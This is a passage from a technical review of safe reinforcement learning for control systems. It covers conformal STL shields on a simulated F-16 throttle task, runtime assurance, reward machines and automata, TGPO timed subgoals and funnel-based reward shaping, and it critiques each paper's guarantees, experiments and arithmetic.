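The policy's choice would pass if the prediction were exact, but it fails once the shield allows for prediction error. In the paper's algorithm, the shield applies the "most permissive" throttle with positive worst-case robustness. If no candidate qualifies, it applies the one with the highest robustness. Beirami and Islam do not define "most permissive". The term most naturally means the setting closest to the policy's request, which here is about 0.39.

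The equation that accompanies the algorithm gives a different rule, which always selects the candidate with the highest worst-case robustness (0.45 in the example), whatever the policy requests. Under that rule, the policy would have no influence on the flight, and the test results would measure how well the linear model works as a controller. Readers can check which rule the public code implements.

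The look-ahead is also much shorter than the formula's horizon. Until second 49.4, none of the predicted moments falls within the last ten seconds, so a shield that applied the formula literally would have nothing to check. In tests, the shield slowed the aircraft's response to a new target, which suggests that it applies the 5 per cent band throughout the flight. If so, it enforces a stricter requirement than the written one.

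### Flights in normal conditions

Beirami and Islam compared the conformal shield with the unshielded policy and with a "rule-based STL shield". The rule-based shield only limits how far the throttle can move in one step. It contains no formula, prediction or robustness value, so "rate limiter" would be a more accurate name.

In normal conditions, all three controllers satisfied the formula. When the target changed from 500 to 450 feet per second, the unshielded policy settled in 2.3 seconds and the rate limiter in 4.7. The conformal shield took 6.3 seconds, almost three times as long as the unshielded policy. All three ended about 1.45 feet per second from the target.

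The formula gives the same pass-or-fail result for all three responses, provided that the aircraft settles before the last ten seconds. It places no limit on the unshielded policy's earlier overshoot of 5.9 per cent. That overshoot was 27 feet per second, enough to leave the 5 per cent band, if the percentage is of the new target, but only 3 feet per second if it is of the change in speed.

These settling times are surprisingly short. To slow from 500 feet per second to within 5 per cent of 450 in 2.3 seconds, an aircraft must decelerate at more than a third of g. Closing the throttle can achieve this only if drag exceeds a third of the aircraft's weight, far more than a fighter normally has in steady level flight. Unless Beirami and Islam measured settling differently, their simulated aircraft responds much faster than a real F-16.

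That is plausible because the simulation calculates only airspeed and engine power. It holds the other aircraft states at their values for straight and level flight, although the benchmark it comes from models the whole aircraft. It therefore omits the coupling between speed and height, which is why PX4 controls throttle and pitch together. On a real aircraft, a shield that opened the throttle to protect the airspeed could also make the aircraft climb.

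### Four levels of stress

Beirami and Islam then tested the same policy, without retraining, at four levels of difficulty. Each controller flew 20 times at each level. The last three columns give the percentage of flights that satisfied the formula.

| Level | Added difficulties | Tolerance and final period | Unshielded | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None | 5%, 10 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
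| Mild | Slower throttle, slight sensor noise | 4%, 8 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | Throttle cap, more noise and delay | 3%, 6 s | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Strong | Different aerodynamics, throttle cap, still more noise and delay, a jump in the target | 2%, 5 s | 60 | 75 | 95 |

At the strong level, the conformal shield failed once in 20 flights and the unshielded policy failed eight times, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the conformal shield beats the rate limiter, which failed five times, is much weaker. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur nearly one time in five. The conformal shield's 19 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 75 to almost 100 per cent.

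The requirement becomes stricter as the conditions get worse, so the table does not separate their effects. The unshielded policy had a mean robustness of 0.006 at the strong level, so its largest error in the final period averaged 1.4 per cent. With the original 5 per cent tolerance, the mean robustness over the same period would have been 0.036, and far fewer flights would probably have failed.

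The paper reports an average robustness of 0.017 for the rate limiter, which cannot be right. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, no flight can have a robustness above 0.02, and a flight that fails has a negative value. The rate limiter fails on a quarter of its flights, so its average can be at most 0.015. Perhaps the software averaged robustness over time instead of taking the value at the worst moment of each flight, or averaged only some of the flights.

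The comparison also does not show how much the conformal error bound contributes, because the conformal shield both predicts the airspeed and allows for errors in the prediction, while the rate limiter does neither. Testing a third shield with the same predictor and an error bound of zero would have separated the two effects. Zhou and colleagues ran such a test for their cars, and adding the conformal margin to an otherwise identical shield raised the share of safe runs from 83.0 to 87.6 per cent. A shield that had no conformal calibration, but required each command to be safe under eight different models of the car at once, did better, with 99.0 per cent of runs safe.

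### How far the guarantee reaches

Beirami and Islam write that the shield ensures the formula is satisfied with the targeted probability. Conformal prediction supports a much weaker claim, about a single prediction.

Each step's prediction has a 30 per cent chance of missing its bounds. By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss in six steps is at most the sum of the six individual probabilities. That sum is 1.8, so the bound is uninformative, since no probability can exceed 1. If the misses were independent, all six predictions would be within their bounds only 12 per cent of the time.

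The last ten seconds contain about 100 steps. To be 95 per cent sure that none of them has a miss, an engineer could divide the permitted 5 per cent by 100, giving a miss rate of 0.05 per cent per step. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (2023) divides by the length of a mission in the same way. A rate this low requires at least 1,999 calibration errors and a much wider bound, which would make the shield intervene more often.

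An airspeed in the middle of the band can be well outside its predicted range and still meet the requirement. The controller can therefore satisfy the requirement far more often than the guarantee suggests. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, which involved cars, the error bound held for 97 per cent of single steps but for none of the complete runs of 500 steps. The cars still kept a safe distance in 79 per cent of the runs.

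Beirami and Islam calibrate the error bound for one step ahead, but the shield forecasts six steps, and each step after the first starts from a prediction that is already slightly wrong. If the model carries each airspeed error forward almost unchanged, the errors can add up to roughly six times the one-step bound. The later steps also need the engine power, but the model predicts only the airspeed. The paper does not explain how the shield handles either problem.

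Conformal prediction also assumes that the errors in flight come from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. Beirami and Islam collected their calibration data from the unshielded policy in normal conditions. At the strong stress level, the aerodynamics, noise and delays are all different. Their algorithm can widen the bound for such changes, but they do not say whether they used this option.

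Even in normal conditions, the shield changes the throttle commands and therefore the flights. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) describes the same problem for a controller that switches between a normal and a safe policy. Recalibrating on shielded flights helps, but the new bound changes the shield's decisions, which changes the flights again. The 95 per cent success rate at the strong level is therefore an experimental result and does not follow from the conformal guarantee.

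Lindemann and colleagues obtained a sounder guarantee in an F-16 simulation with 16 states. They predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. For each of 5,680 calibration flights, they calculated one error, the difference between the predicted and actual robustness of the whole formula. Using one error per flight avoids both the sum over steps and the dependence between successive samples. With the miss rate set at 5 per cent, the resulting error bound held on 96 of 100 test flights. But their program predicts violations without acting on them, so it cannot make later flights differ from those used for calibration.

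### Correcting commands with a known model

Baird and Coogan (2023), in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, obtain a stronger guarantee by assuming that the shield knows exactly how the system moves. At every step, their program searches for a sequence of future commands that meets two conditions:

- The formula holds at every relevant moment, including recent ones for which its horizon has not yet passed.
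- The sequence ends in a set of states from which some known strategy can satisfy the formula forever.

Among all such sequences, the program picks one whose first command is as close as possible to the original controller's. It applies that command and repeats the search at the next step. Baird and Coogan prove that if a suitable sequence exists at the start, one will exist at every later step, so the system never violates the formula.

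Their example is a point that moves along a line, with a controller that sets its acceleration. The point must stay between positions 0.9 and 1.1, but it may leave for up to two seconds if it then returns for at least two:

$$\neg\,\text{in} \rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,2]}\,\text{in}$$

Baird and Coogan gave the shield an original controller that always commands full acceleration. With one-second steps, the point stayed at 1.1 for two seconds, moved to 2.1 for two seconds and then returned to 1.1 for another two. The shield satisfied the formula exactly, but because it changes commands as little as possible, it let the controller use the whole exception. The formula limits how long the point may stay outside but not how far it may go. In a later example, they added a condition about position 1.3.

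Their method would suit the F-16 formula's timing better than a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 440 feet per second and can gain at most 3 feet per second each second. It needs almost 12 seconds to reach 475 feet per second, so it must start to accelerate by about second 38 to be inside the band at second 50. A search that extends to the end of the flight would intervene then, but not earlier, since the formula allows any speed before second 50.

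The guarantee depends on an exact model without wind, sensor noise or delay, and Baird and Coogan leave bounded uncertainty to future work. The search can also be slow. In their example, it took about 0.01 seconds for each one-second step and 0.04 to 0.05 seconds for each quarter-second step. The search is difficult because it has to choose between alternatives, such as when to return to the permitted range. The F-16 requirement contains no such choices, so with a linear model the search would be much easier.

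### Training for a requirement or enforcing it

An engineer can change a shield's requirement without retraining the policy, whereas changing a reward requires retraining. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes shields that depend only on the specification, a simplified model of the environment and the commands they monitor. Such a shield can work with any learned policy, however complex. The main drawback is that the shield needs the model to identify unsafe commands.

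A reward can influence behaviour long before a requirement is at risk. A policy trained over whole flights can learn to start accelerating at second 38 without any model on board, while a shield can only act within its look-ahead. Training also avoids the shield's extra computation in flight. But a policy trained to maximise average reward can still violate the requirement occasionally if doing so improves performance elsewhere.

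*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. The policies choose a command and how long to wait before the next one, and the aim is to stay stable with as few commands as possible. In one approach, a shield predicts the next state and switches to a conventional controller if that state would be unsafe. The other approach used the same safety condition only as a penalty during training. Its best policies had violation rates of up to 35 per cent and needed commands more often than the shielded policies.

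Training with a shield can produce a policy that relies on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking. In one two-dimensional docking experiment, agents trained with a shield succeeded on 92 per cent of attempts with the shield on and 34 per cent with it off. When training also penalised each intervention, which gave the agents less reason to depend on the shield, the figures were 73 and 46 per cent.

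Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward generally matters more for training than a shield does. Their most consistent results came from agents that trained without a shield and received a penalty for each violation. Beirami and Islam also trained without a shield, so their policy could not learn to depend on one. However, the policy also never learned to fly with a shield changing its commands, which may explain some of the slower settling.

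Some tasks also need a shield during training, for example when a real robot learns by trial and error. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) enforces STL tasks throughout learning, including timed visits to moving targets. Such a shield has to steer the vehicle towards targets as well as away from danger, so it makes more of the decisions otherwise left to the policy.

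A satisfaction rate is therefore not enough to evaluate a shielded controller. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control*, a master's thesis by Zubyk (2026), measures safety compliance, mission success and computational overhead separately in simulated waypoint flights, with and without disturbances. A shield that kept a drone safe by preventing it from reaching its waypoints would score well on compliance and badly on mission success. It also helps to know how often the shield intervenes, because this shows how much of the result is due to the policy. Zhou and colleagues report that their main shield changed 6.6 per cent of the commands, but Beirami and Islam give no such figure for the F-16.

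## Reward machines: rewards that remember the stage of a mission

A mission such as "visit A, then B, then return home, always inside the fence" requires different behaviour at different stages. Halfway between A and home, a drone that has not yet visited A should fly to A, while one that has visited both waypoints should fly home, so the controller cannot choose a direction from position alone. Storing the raw history, as Aksaray and colleagues do, would solve this, but for this mission it is enough to store one number for the current stage.

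A reward machine keeps track of the mission's stage and uses it to set the reward. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of stages, a rule that gives the next stage from the current stage and the latest events, and a reward function for each stage. A separate program detects the events, such as "within 5 metres of A". The policy receives the stage as an extra input, which restores the Markov property because the next stage and the reward then depend only on the current state, stage and action.

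None of the papers on reward machines and related methods in this section tested its method on a real or simulated aircraft. The closest test used a simulated lunar lander.

### A machine for three waypoints

In STL, the mission is $F\big(A \wedge F(B \wedge F\,\text{home})\big) \wedge G\,\text{inside}$. Its machine has three working stages and two final ones:

| Present stage | Event | Next stage |
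|---|---|---|
| 1: fly to A | reaches A | 2 |
| 2: fly to B | reaches B | 3 |
| 3: fly home | reaches home | finished |
| 1, 2 or 3 | leaves the fence | failed |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged. Passing over home in stage 1, for example, has no effect.

The designer still has to choose the rewards. The next table compares three choices on a six-step flight. The first gives a reward of 1 at the end of the mission. The second gives 1 for each waypoint, including home. The third gives a reward at every step, with larger rewards at later stages.

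| Step | Position | Stage after the step | Reward at the end only | Reward per waypoint | Reward per step in stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near home | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | at A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | between A and B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | at B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | between B and home | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | at home | finished | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| | | **Total** | **1** | **3** | **9** |

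Suppose a second drone reaches A at step 2 and loiters there. Under the first two choices it earns nothing more for staying, but under the third it earns 1 at every step, and by step 11 it has earned more than the drone that completed the mission. If training flights last up to 60 steps, the loitering drone earns 59, and a drone that visits A and B but never returns home earns 116. One remedy is to let the training flight continue after the return and give 3 for each remaining step. The complete mission then earns 171, the most of the three.

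Rewarding each waypoint once prevents loitering but can still favour the wrong policy. For example, a policy that completes the mission on 60 per cent of flights and leaves the fence before reaching A on the rest receives an average reward of 1.8. A policy that always reaches A and B but never returns home receives 2.

With a single reward at the end, the first policy earns 0.6 and the second earns nothing. Without discounting, the average return is the probability of completing the mission. Discounting also favours faster completion. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a safe route that always completes the mission in 100 steps earns 0.37, while a shortcut that takes 50 steps but succeeds only 70 per cent of the time earns 0.42 on average.

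The number of stages depends on the mission. Visiting ten waypoints in a fixed order requires ten stages before completion. If the waypoints can be visited in any order, the reward machine needs a stage for each possible set of waypoints already visited, for a total of 1,024 including the complete set. Because a reward machine has a finite number of stages, it cannot keep an unlimited count of visits.

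### Learning from every stage at once

A learner can use the machine's structure to learn about several stages from each flight. Suppose a drone in stage 1 passes over B. The machine stays in stage 1, but the same movement would have completed stage 2. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore give the learner one experience per stage for every step, each with the reward and next stage that would have followed. This works for algorithms that can learn from behaviour other than the current policy's own, such as Q-learning and DDPG, but PPO cannot use it directly.

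They tested this on a simulated two-legged robot, the HalfCheetah, which had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With the extra experiences, it completed nine laps on average. Without them, DDPG did no better than random even after 30 million steps. A third method trained a separate policy for each stage and managed about six laps, because each policy ran at full speed to its own end point and overshot. A drone trained with separate policies might arrive at A too fast to turn efficiently towards B.

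They also derived a shaping potential for each stage automatically. This helped on grids but not in tasks with continuous states. A potential that depends only on the stage gives a drone no feedback about whether it is approaching the next waypoint.

### Automata with distances

In 2023, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues added distances to the potential in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*. A symbolic automaton resembles a reward machine, but its transitions are labeled directly with conditions on measured quantities, such as $x \ge 4$. It can represent STL requirements in discrete time. The learner receives one fixed reward when it reaches the accepting state. Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that a policy with the highest expected total reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the automaton, the same relation as in the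 drone example. Such a policy may still sometimes fail the requirement, because wind can make it impossible to satisfy.

The potential estimates the remaining distance. If A is 100 metres away, B is 80 metres beyond A and home is 60 metres from B, the estimate is 240 metres. The controller earns a small reward for each metre of progress and none for loitering.

The team's second theorem states that this shaping preserves the best policy, but the theorem needs the condition on final states from Ng and colleagues' theorem. The potential as printed is zero only after success. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away and reaching it earns 10. A policy that succeeds on 40 per cent of flights and otherwise ends where it started averages 8, including shaping. A policy that always stops 1 metre short earns 9 from shaping alone. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every training flight removes the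 second policy's advantage.

The tests used grids, including a 25 by 25 grid on which the agent had to visit A, B and C in order. The agent learned nothing useful in 50,000 training iterations with the final reward alone, but it learned successful policies relatively quickly with the shaped reward. The team could not run Aksaray and colleagues' method on this task because it had to store too many histories.

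Deadlines make these automata larger. "Reach the goal within $\tau$ steps" requires one state per time step, so a one-minute deadline at 50 steps a second requires about 3,000 states.

A clock is more compact. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines, so that a transition can require, for example, that a taxi pick up its passenger within 14 time units. The designer can also penalize every unit of delay. The paper uses Q-tables, which need a separate entry for each clock value. A clock that counts to 60 has 62 values, including zero and "more than 60", and two such clocks have 3,844 combinations. A neural network could instead take each clock as one extra input. Its reward machines specify rewards directly, so there is no separate formula for the best policy to satisfy.

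### From an STL formula to a machine

Bozkurt and colleagues build the reward machine from the formula automatically. Their construction covers full STL, including nested operators and unbounded time intervals, but it checks the formula only when the learner receives an observation.

An existing translation first turns the formula into an alternating timed automaton with one clock. Where the formula has an "or", the learner chooses between the options through an extra action alongside its flight command. An "and" splits the automaton into copies that must all succeed. When a time interval starts, a new copy starts its own clock from zero.

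The example requires a system to eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and, from some moment on, to return within one time unit whenever it leaves. The automaton has five states, which can be called waiting (the return rule is not yet in force), watching (the rule is in force), timing (the system is outside the region and the clock is running), returned and late. Watching and returned are the accepting states, which earn a reward.

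The machine spreads a total weight of 1 over these states. If the system is outside, half the weight in "watching" stays there and half moves to a new copy in "timing". To encourage a safety margin, the machine treats positions near the edge as partly outside. At position 3.1, for example, it counts the system as 60 per cent inside. The reward is 0.1 times the weight in the accepting states:

| Position | Time since last observation | Watching | Timing | Returned | Late | Reward |
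|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | start of example | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At the first observation, the learner chooses to activate the rule. The next three positions are all inside the region, so the system never actually violates the rule. But because it spent too long near the edge, a tenth of the weight ends up in "late" and never earns a reward again. With a yes-or-no test, the reward would have been 0.10 each time.

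The policy receives the list of clocks and weights as input. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy whose expected return is 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. They do not prove that the best available policy satisfies the formula, or that every policy that satisfies it earns 1. In the example, even a system that comes back on time earns slightly less than 1, because the weight in "timing" earns nothing while the system is away.

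Below 1, a higher return does not necessarily mean a higher chance of satisfying the formula. Suppose a stricter formula applies the return rule from the start, so that a single late return violates it permanently, and we use the yes-or-no test. If the system is outside at two observations 0.6 time units apart and back inside after another 0.6, it is late for the first clock but not for the second. Half the weight is lost, but the other half can still earn rewards for the rest of the run, although the formula can no longer be satisfied. Returning on time also weakens the incentive to avoid later violations. After three observations outside and a return in time, seven eighths of the weight is permanently in "returned", so any later violation can remove at most an eighth of the reward.

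The formula fixes the number of automaton states, but the list of clocks can grow without limit. Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries in their experiments and treat any further entry as a failure. Under the earlier battery rule, which requires a return home within a minute of any low reading, every observation starts another one-minute clock while the battery is low and the drone is away from home. At 50 observations a second, the list is full after one second. Storing ranges of clock values, which the paper proposes as future work, would help.

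#### Five simulated tasks

The experiments used a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, one scaled position $x$ had to exceed 3, then fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required $x$ to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of every visit to either target. (The printed conditions for this central range contradict each other, evidently because of a sign error.)

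Bozkurt and colleagues trained all policies with PPO for 400,000 steps, with five training runs per method. For comparison, they gave other policies the last 5, 50 or 500 values of $x$, or a recurrent network that can learn what to remember. These comparison policies received online robustness as their reward.

On the easier task, the reward machine soon reached a satisfaction rate of 100 per cent and beat the alternatives everywhere except on one robot arm, where the alternatives were competitive. On the harder task, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near 100 per cent. Replacing the soft edges with a yes-or-no test made little difference to the satisfaction rate but usually lowered robustness.

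The reward machine changes both the policy's memory and its reward, so the experiments do not show which matters more. Testing a policy with the machine's memory and a robustness reward would have separated the two effects. The tests also cover only part of the general construction, because the team used ordinary automata for the order of visits and the safety limits, and the timed automaton only for the 30-step return.

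### Events from an online monitor

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) keep the machine small by designing it by hand and using STL only to define its events. An online monitor computes the lower and upper robustness bounds introduced by Deshmukh and colleagues. An event occurs when the lower bound rises to a chosen threshold or the upper bound falls to a chosen threshold. These bounds make poor rewards but work well as triggers. For example, once the upper bound for "reach B within a minute" is negative, the machine could switch the drone to a stage for returning home.

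The designer fixes the number of stages, so it does not grow with the length of a time interval. The monitor stores the recent measurements instead. Several machines can run in parallel, and the learner receives a weighted sum of their rewards.

The policy can also receive the robustness of each event formula, preferably a formula with a short horizon, but this may still leave out information it needs. For example, if an event occurs after ten dangerous steps in a row, the lowest margin over the last ten steps does not show whether the drone has been in danger for two steps or nine.

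In the first test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on a grid. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, agents with a reward machine took 27 steps and earned 0.98 out of a possible 1, averaged over five training runs, while ordinary PPO agents took 926 steps and earned 0.20. Part of the advantage may come from the machine's separate reward for picking up the key, which the ordinary agents did not receive.

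The cart-pole test shows the loitering problem in practice. The cart had to visit region A on the left, then go to region B on the right and stay there, without dropping the pole. The reward per step was 1 at first, 2 after the cart had visited A and 10 while it was in B. In some training runs, the cart stayed on the left after visiting A and collected about 800 points per episode. The correct policy of going on to B and staying there would have earned far more, but the learner had not found it.

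Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ends the episode when the cart is stuck:

$$F_{[100,200]}\,G_{[0,300]}\,(x < 0)$$

The formula holds if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points. The rule can end an episode no earlier than step 400 of 500, but that was enough to change what the agents learned. An agent could evade the rule by briefly crossing the centre, so the rule helps with exploration but doesn't guarantee that the cart will go to B.

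In the third test, a simulated car on a motorway had to avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane. A larger penalty for ten steps outside the right lane made the car more often satisfy a separate requirement to stay in that lane for at least one 15-step stretch. The paper does not prove for any of the tasks that the best policy satisfies the requirements, so the designer has to check this for each machine and choice of rewards.

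### Reward monitors for finite traces

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, generate a graded reward at every step from a formula in linear temporal logic on finite traces. This logic describes runs that end, as training flights do, and counts steps instead of seconds. Their monitors give each formula a value between 0 and 1, whereas the earlier *RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) turned a monitor's verdicts into fixed rewards such as 1, 0 and −1.

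A monitor uses registers to store the lowest value so far for "always" and the highest so far for "eventually". The number of monitor states grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. But the logic has no time intervals, so a one-minute deadline at 50 steps a second would need a formula with about 3,000 "next step" operators. Adalat and Belardinelli suggest adding timed operators in future work.

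Their correctness theorem states that the reward register always equals the value of the formula on the run so far. The printed rules do not achieve this when the order of events matters. For "a, and eventually b", the monitor compares the current value of a with the highest value of b so far. A drone that visits A and then B would score 0, while one that visits B and then A would score 1. One fix is to store the highest value of a so far and compare it with the current value of b.

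The theorem also concerns only the value at each step, whereas the learner maximises the sum over all steps. Suppose the requirement is "always above 10 metres", with a value of 0 at 10 metres and 1 at 20. The flight at 14, 12, 11, 9.5 and 12 metres violates the requirement, but its running minimum is 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, a total of 0.7. A steady flight at 11 metres complies but earns only 0.5 over the same five steps.

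A separate safety rule can correct this preference. Once a run violates a pure safety formula, the monitor blocks all other rewards and gives a fixed penalty at every remaining step. With a penalty of −1, the flight that dips to 9.5 metres would earn −1.3. With a penalty of 0, which the paper also allows, that flight would still earn more than the steady flight. This rule suits a geofence better than SpecGuard's sum of scores does.

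The published method adds the monitor's state to the learner's state but leaves out the registers, even though the reward depends on them. A designer should therefore give the policy the register values as well.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors, yes-or-no monitors and hand-written rewards on twelve simulated tasks. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training. On the lunar lander, the graded monitor scored 45.6 per cent, the yes-or-no monitor 43.4 and the hand-written reward 57.5. The largest gap between the two kinds of monitor was on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing upwards, where the graded monitor scored 94.8 per cent and the yes-or-no monitor 4.8. The graded version of that task also had an extra formula that rewarded speed, so the gap does not measure the effect of grading alone.

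## Deadlines: planned arrival times and moving bounds

A requirement such as "reach the pad between seconds 40 and 50" allows the drone to arrive at any time in that window. Automata that count time steps need thousands of states for such a deadline, and SpecGuard's waypoint score does not account for it. Another option is to choose an arrival time, either by hand or with a search program, and give the policy a clock. "Be on the pad at second 45" is then an ordinary goal, because the policy can observe both the distance and the time left.

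### Splitting a formula into timed subgoals

Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, search for good arrival times while they train the policy. The name stands for Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization. Take a one-minute mission:

$$F_{[0,30]}\,A \;\wedge\; F_{[40,50]}\,G_{[0,5]}\,\text{pad} \;\wedge\; G_{[0,60]}\,\neg B$$

The drone must visit A in the first 30 seconds, reach the pad between seconds 40 and 50, stay there for five seconds, and keep out of B throughout. TGPO introduces a time variable for each "eventually":

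- **First subgoal:** be at A at time $t_1$, between 0 and 30.
- **Second subgoal:** be on the pad from $t_2$ to $t_2+5$, with $t_2$ between 40 and 50.
- **Standing constraint:** stay out of B from 0 to 60.

Once the arrival times are set, for example to 20 and 42 seconds, the mission is a known sequence of goals. When one "eventually" is nested inside another, its time interval is measured from the arrival time of the outer one. For example, $F_{[0,30]}(A \wedge F_{[5,20]}\,C)$ becomes "at A at $t_1$, and at C between 5 and 20 seconds later".

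The policy receives these planned times as input. It also receives the clock, the number of subgoals completed, a flag for a stay in progress and a record of broken constraints, which together serve the same purpose as the stage in a reward machine. For the simulated quadrotor, the rewards are:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step | 0.5 times the margin for the current subgoal, which is negative outside its region |
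| The drone completes a subgoal at the planned time | 20 |
| The drone has completed all subgoals and broken no constraint | 20 |
| Every step after the drone breaks a constraint | −3 |

The learner also receives the robustness of the whole formula at the last step.

The distance term gives the learner the guidance that SpecGuard's waypoint score lacks. It also encourages the drone to fly to each subgoal immediately and wait there. If the drone can reach A in 8 seconds but is scheduled to arrive at 20, it earns more reward by hovering at A for 12 seconds than by flying slowly.

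Under the printed rules, a subgoal counts only if the drone is there at the planned step. A drone that passes through A at second 18 and has left by second 20 gets no credit, even though it satisfied that part of the formula. The same flight would earn full credit under a plan with $t_1 = 18$. For a stay, the rules check only the first and last steps. A drone can leave the pad for three of the five seconds and still complete the subgoal, and only the distance term and the final robustness penalize the absence.

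### Searching for the times

PPO already trains a value function, or critic, which estimates the return from a given state. In TGPO the critic also takes the planned times as input, so it can estimate how well a schedule will work before the drone flies it.

The search uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample likely values. It starts from a random schedule and proposes moving one of the times by one step. It accepts the change if the critic's value rises. If the value falls by an amount $x$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-x}$, so a fall of 2 is accepted about 14 per cent of the time. Accepting some falls helps the search escape from a schedule that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Meng and colleagues run 512 searches in parallel, each with 500 proposals, and keep the best schedule from each.

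Early in training, the critic is unreliable, so the search supplies only 40 to 50 per cent of the schedules. Random draws supply a similar share, and the remaining tenth comes from a store of the schedules that achieved the highest robustness. Before a test flight, the program picks the schedule with the highest estimated value, and the policy flies it without changes.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to visit two regions in either order. The critic gave low values to schedules that left too little time to reach the first region or to travel from there to the second. The high-value schedules formed two separate areas, one for each order, and the policy could follow schedules from both.

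The critic estimates return, though, which is only a proxy for the chance of satisfying the formula. The reward as printed gives the drone the 20-point completion bonus at every step from completion until the flight ends. Unless the flight ends at completion, the search will therefore prefer early schedules to ones with more room for delay. In one of the team's checks, some schedules for a complicated formula had high values but low robustness.

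### TGPO on a simulated quadrotor

Meng and colleagues tested five simulated systems, with ten formulas for each system and seven training runs per formula. The quadrotor policy sets the lifting force of each motor, and its missions last 100 steps of 0.1 seconds. In one of the harder missions, the drone must reach one region between 2.5 and 3 seconds, a second region 2 to 2.8 seconds later, and then two more. It must stay in each of the last three for half a second to a second while avoiding obstacles.

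TGPO with the guided search satisfied the formula on 86.5 per cent of quadrotor flights and 61.6 per cent of runs on the four-legged robot, while most of the earlier methods stayed below 10 per cent on each. The gap was much smaller for a point moving in a plane, where Aksaray and colleagues' method, adapted to PPO and given the whole history, reached 84.1 per cent against TGPO's 87.5. The earlier methods had an advantage in testing, because the team gave them ten attempts from each starting state and counted the best.

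Further tests on the moving point show which parts of the reward matter:

| Reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Final robustness only | 11.7 |
| Final robustness and constraint penalty | 46.9 |
| The same, plus the reward for each subgoal | 49.8 |
| Final robustness, constraint penalty and distance term | 84.6 |
| Full reward | 89.0 |

The distance term makes the largest difference once the constraint penalty is in place. The search contributes less, since TGPO still reached 80.3 per cent with random schedules in training, and with seven training runs the gap to 89.0 per cent could be due to chance. Training only on schedules from the search, or only on stored ones, lowered the rate to between 54 and 61 per cent. Much of TGPO's lead over the earlier methods may therefore come from having any schedule at all, since the distance term needs one.

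The quadrotor result is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in real flight. The equations leave out wind, sensor noise and motor lag, and the policy changes the motor forces only ten times a second, compared with 200 in Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's simulation.

TGPO also does not handle formulas with "or" or formulas with an "eventually" inside an "always". That excludes the patrol and the battery rule, because each would need a separate arrival time for every moment the inner requirement applies. The tests used at most five time variables.

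### Funnels: a bound that tightens

Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose the time. They take a condition $\psi$ without temporal operators, such as "less than 2 metres above the pad", and require its robustness to stay above a bound that rises during the flight. The bound is $\rho_{\max} - \gamma(t)$, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest robustness possible and

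$$\gamma(t) = (\gamma_0 - \gamma_\infty)\,e^{-lt} + \gamma_\infty, \qquad l = \frac{1}{t^*}\ln\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma_\infty}{\rho_{\max}-\gamma_\infty}.$$

$\gamma_0$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible robustness, so the bound permits any starting state. $\gamma_\infty$ is a positive constant smaller than $\rho_{\max}$. The choice of $l$ makes the bound reach zero at time $t^*$, and $\psi$ must hold from then on. (The paper's text has $\gamma(t^*) = 0$, but its formula gives $\gamma(t^*) = \rho_{\max}$.) For "always from $a$ to $b$", $t^*$ is $a$. For "eventually", the designer picks any time in the interval as $t^*$.

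The reward is the amount by which the robustness exceeds the bound:

$$r_t = \rho_\psi(s_t) + \gamma(t) - \rho_{\max}$$

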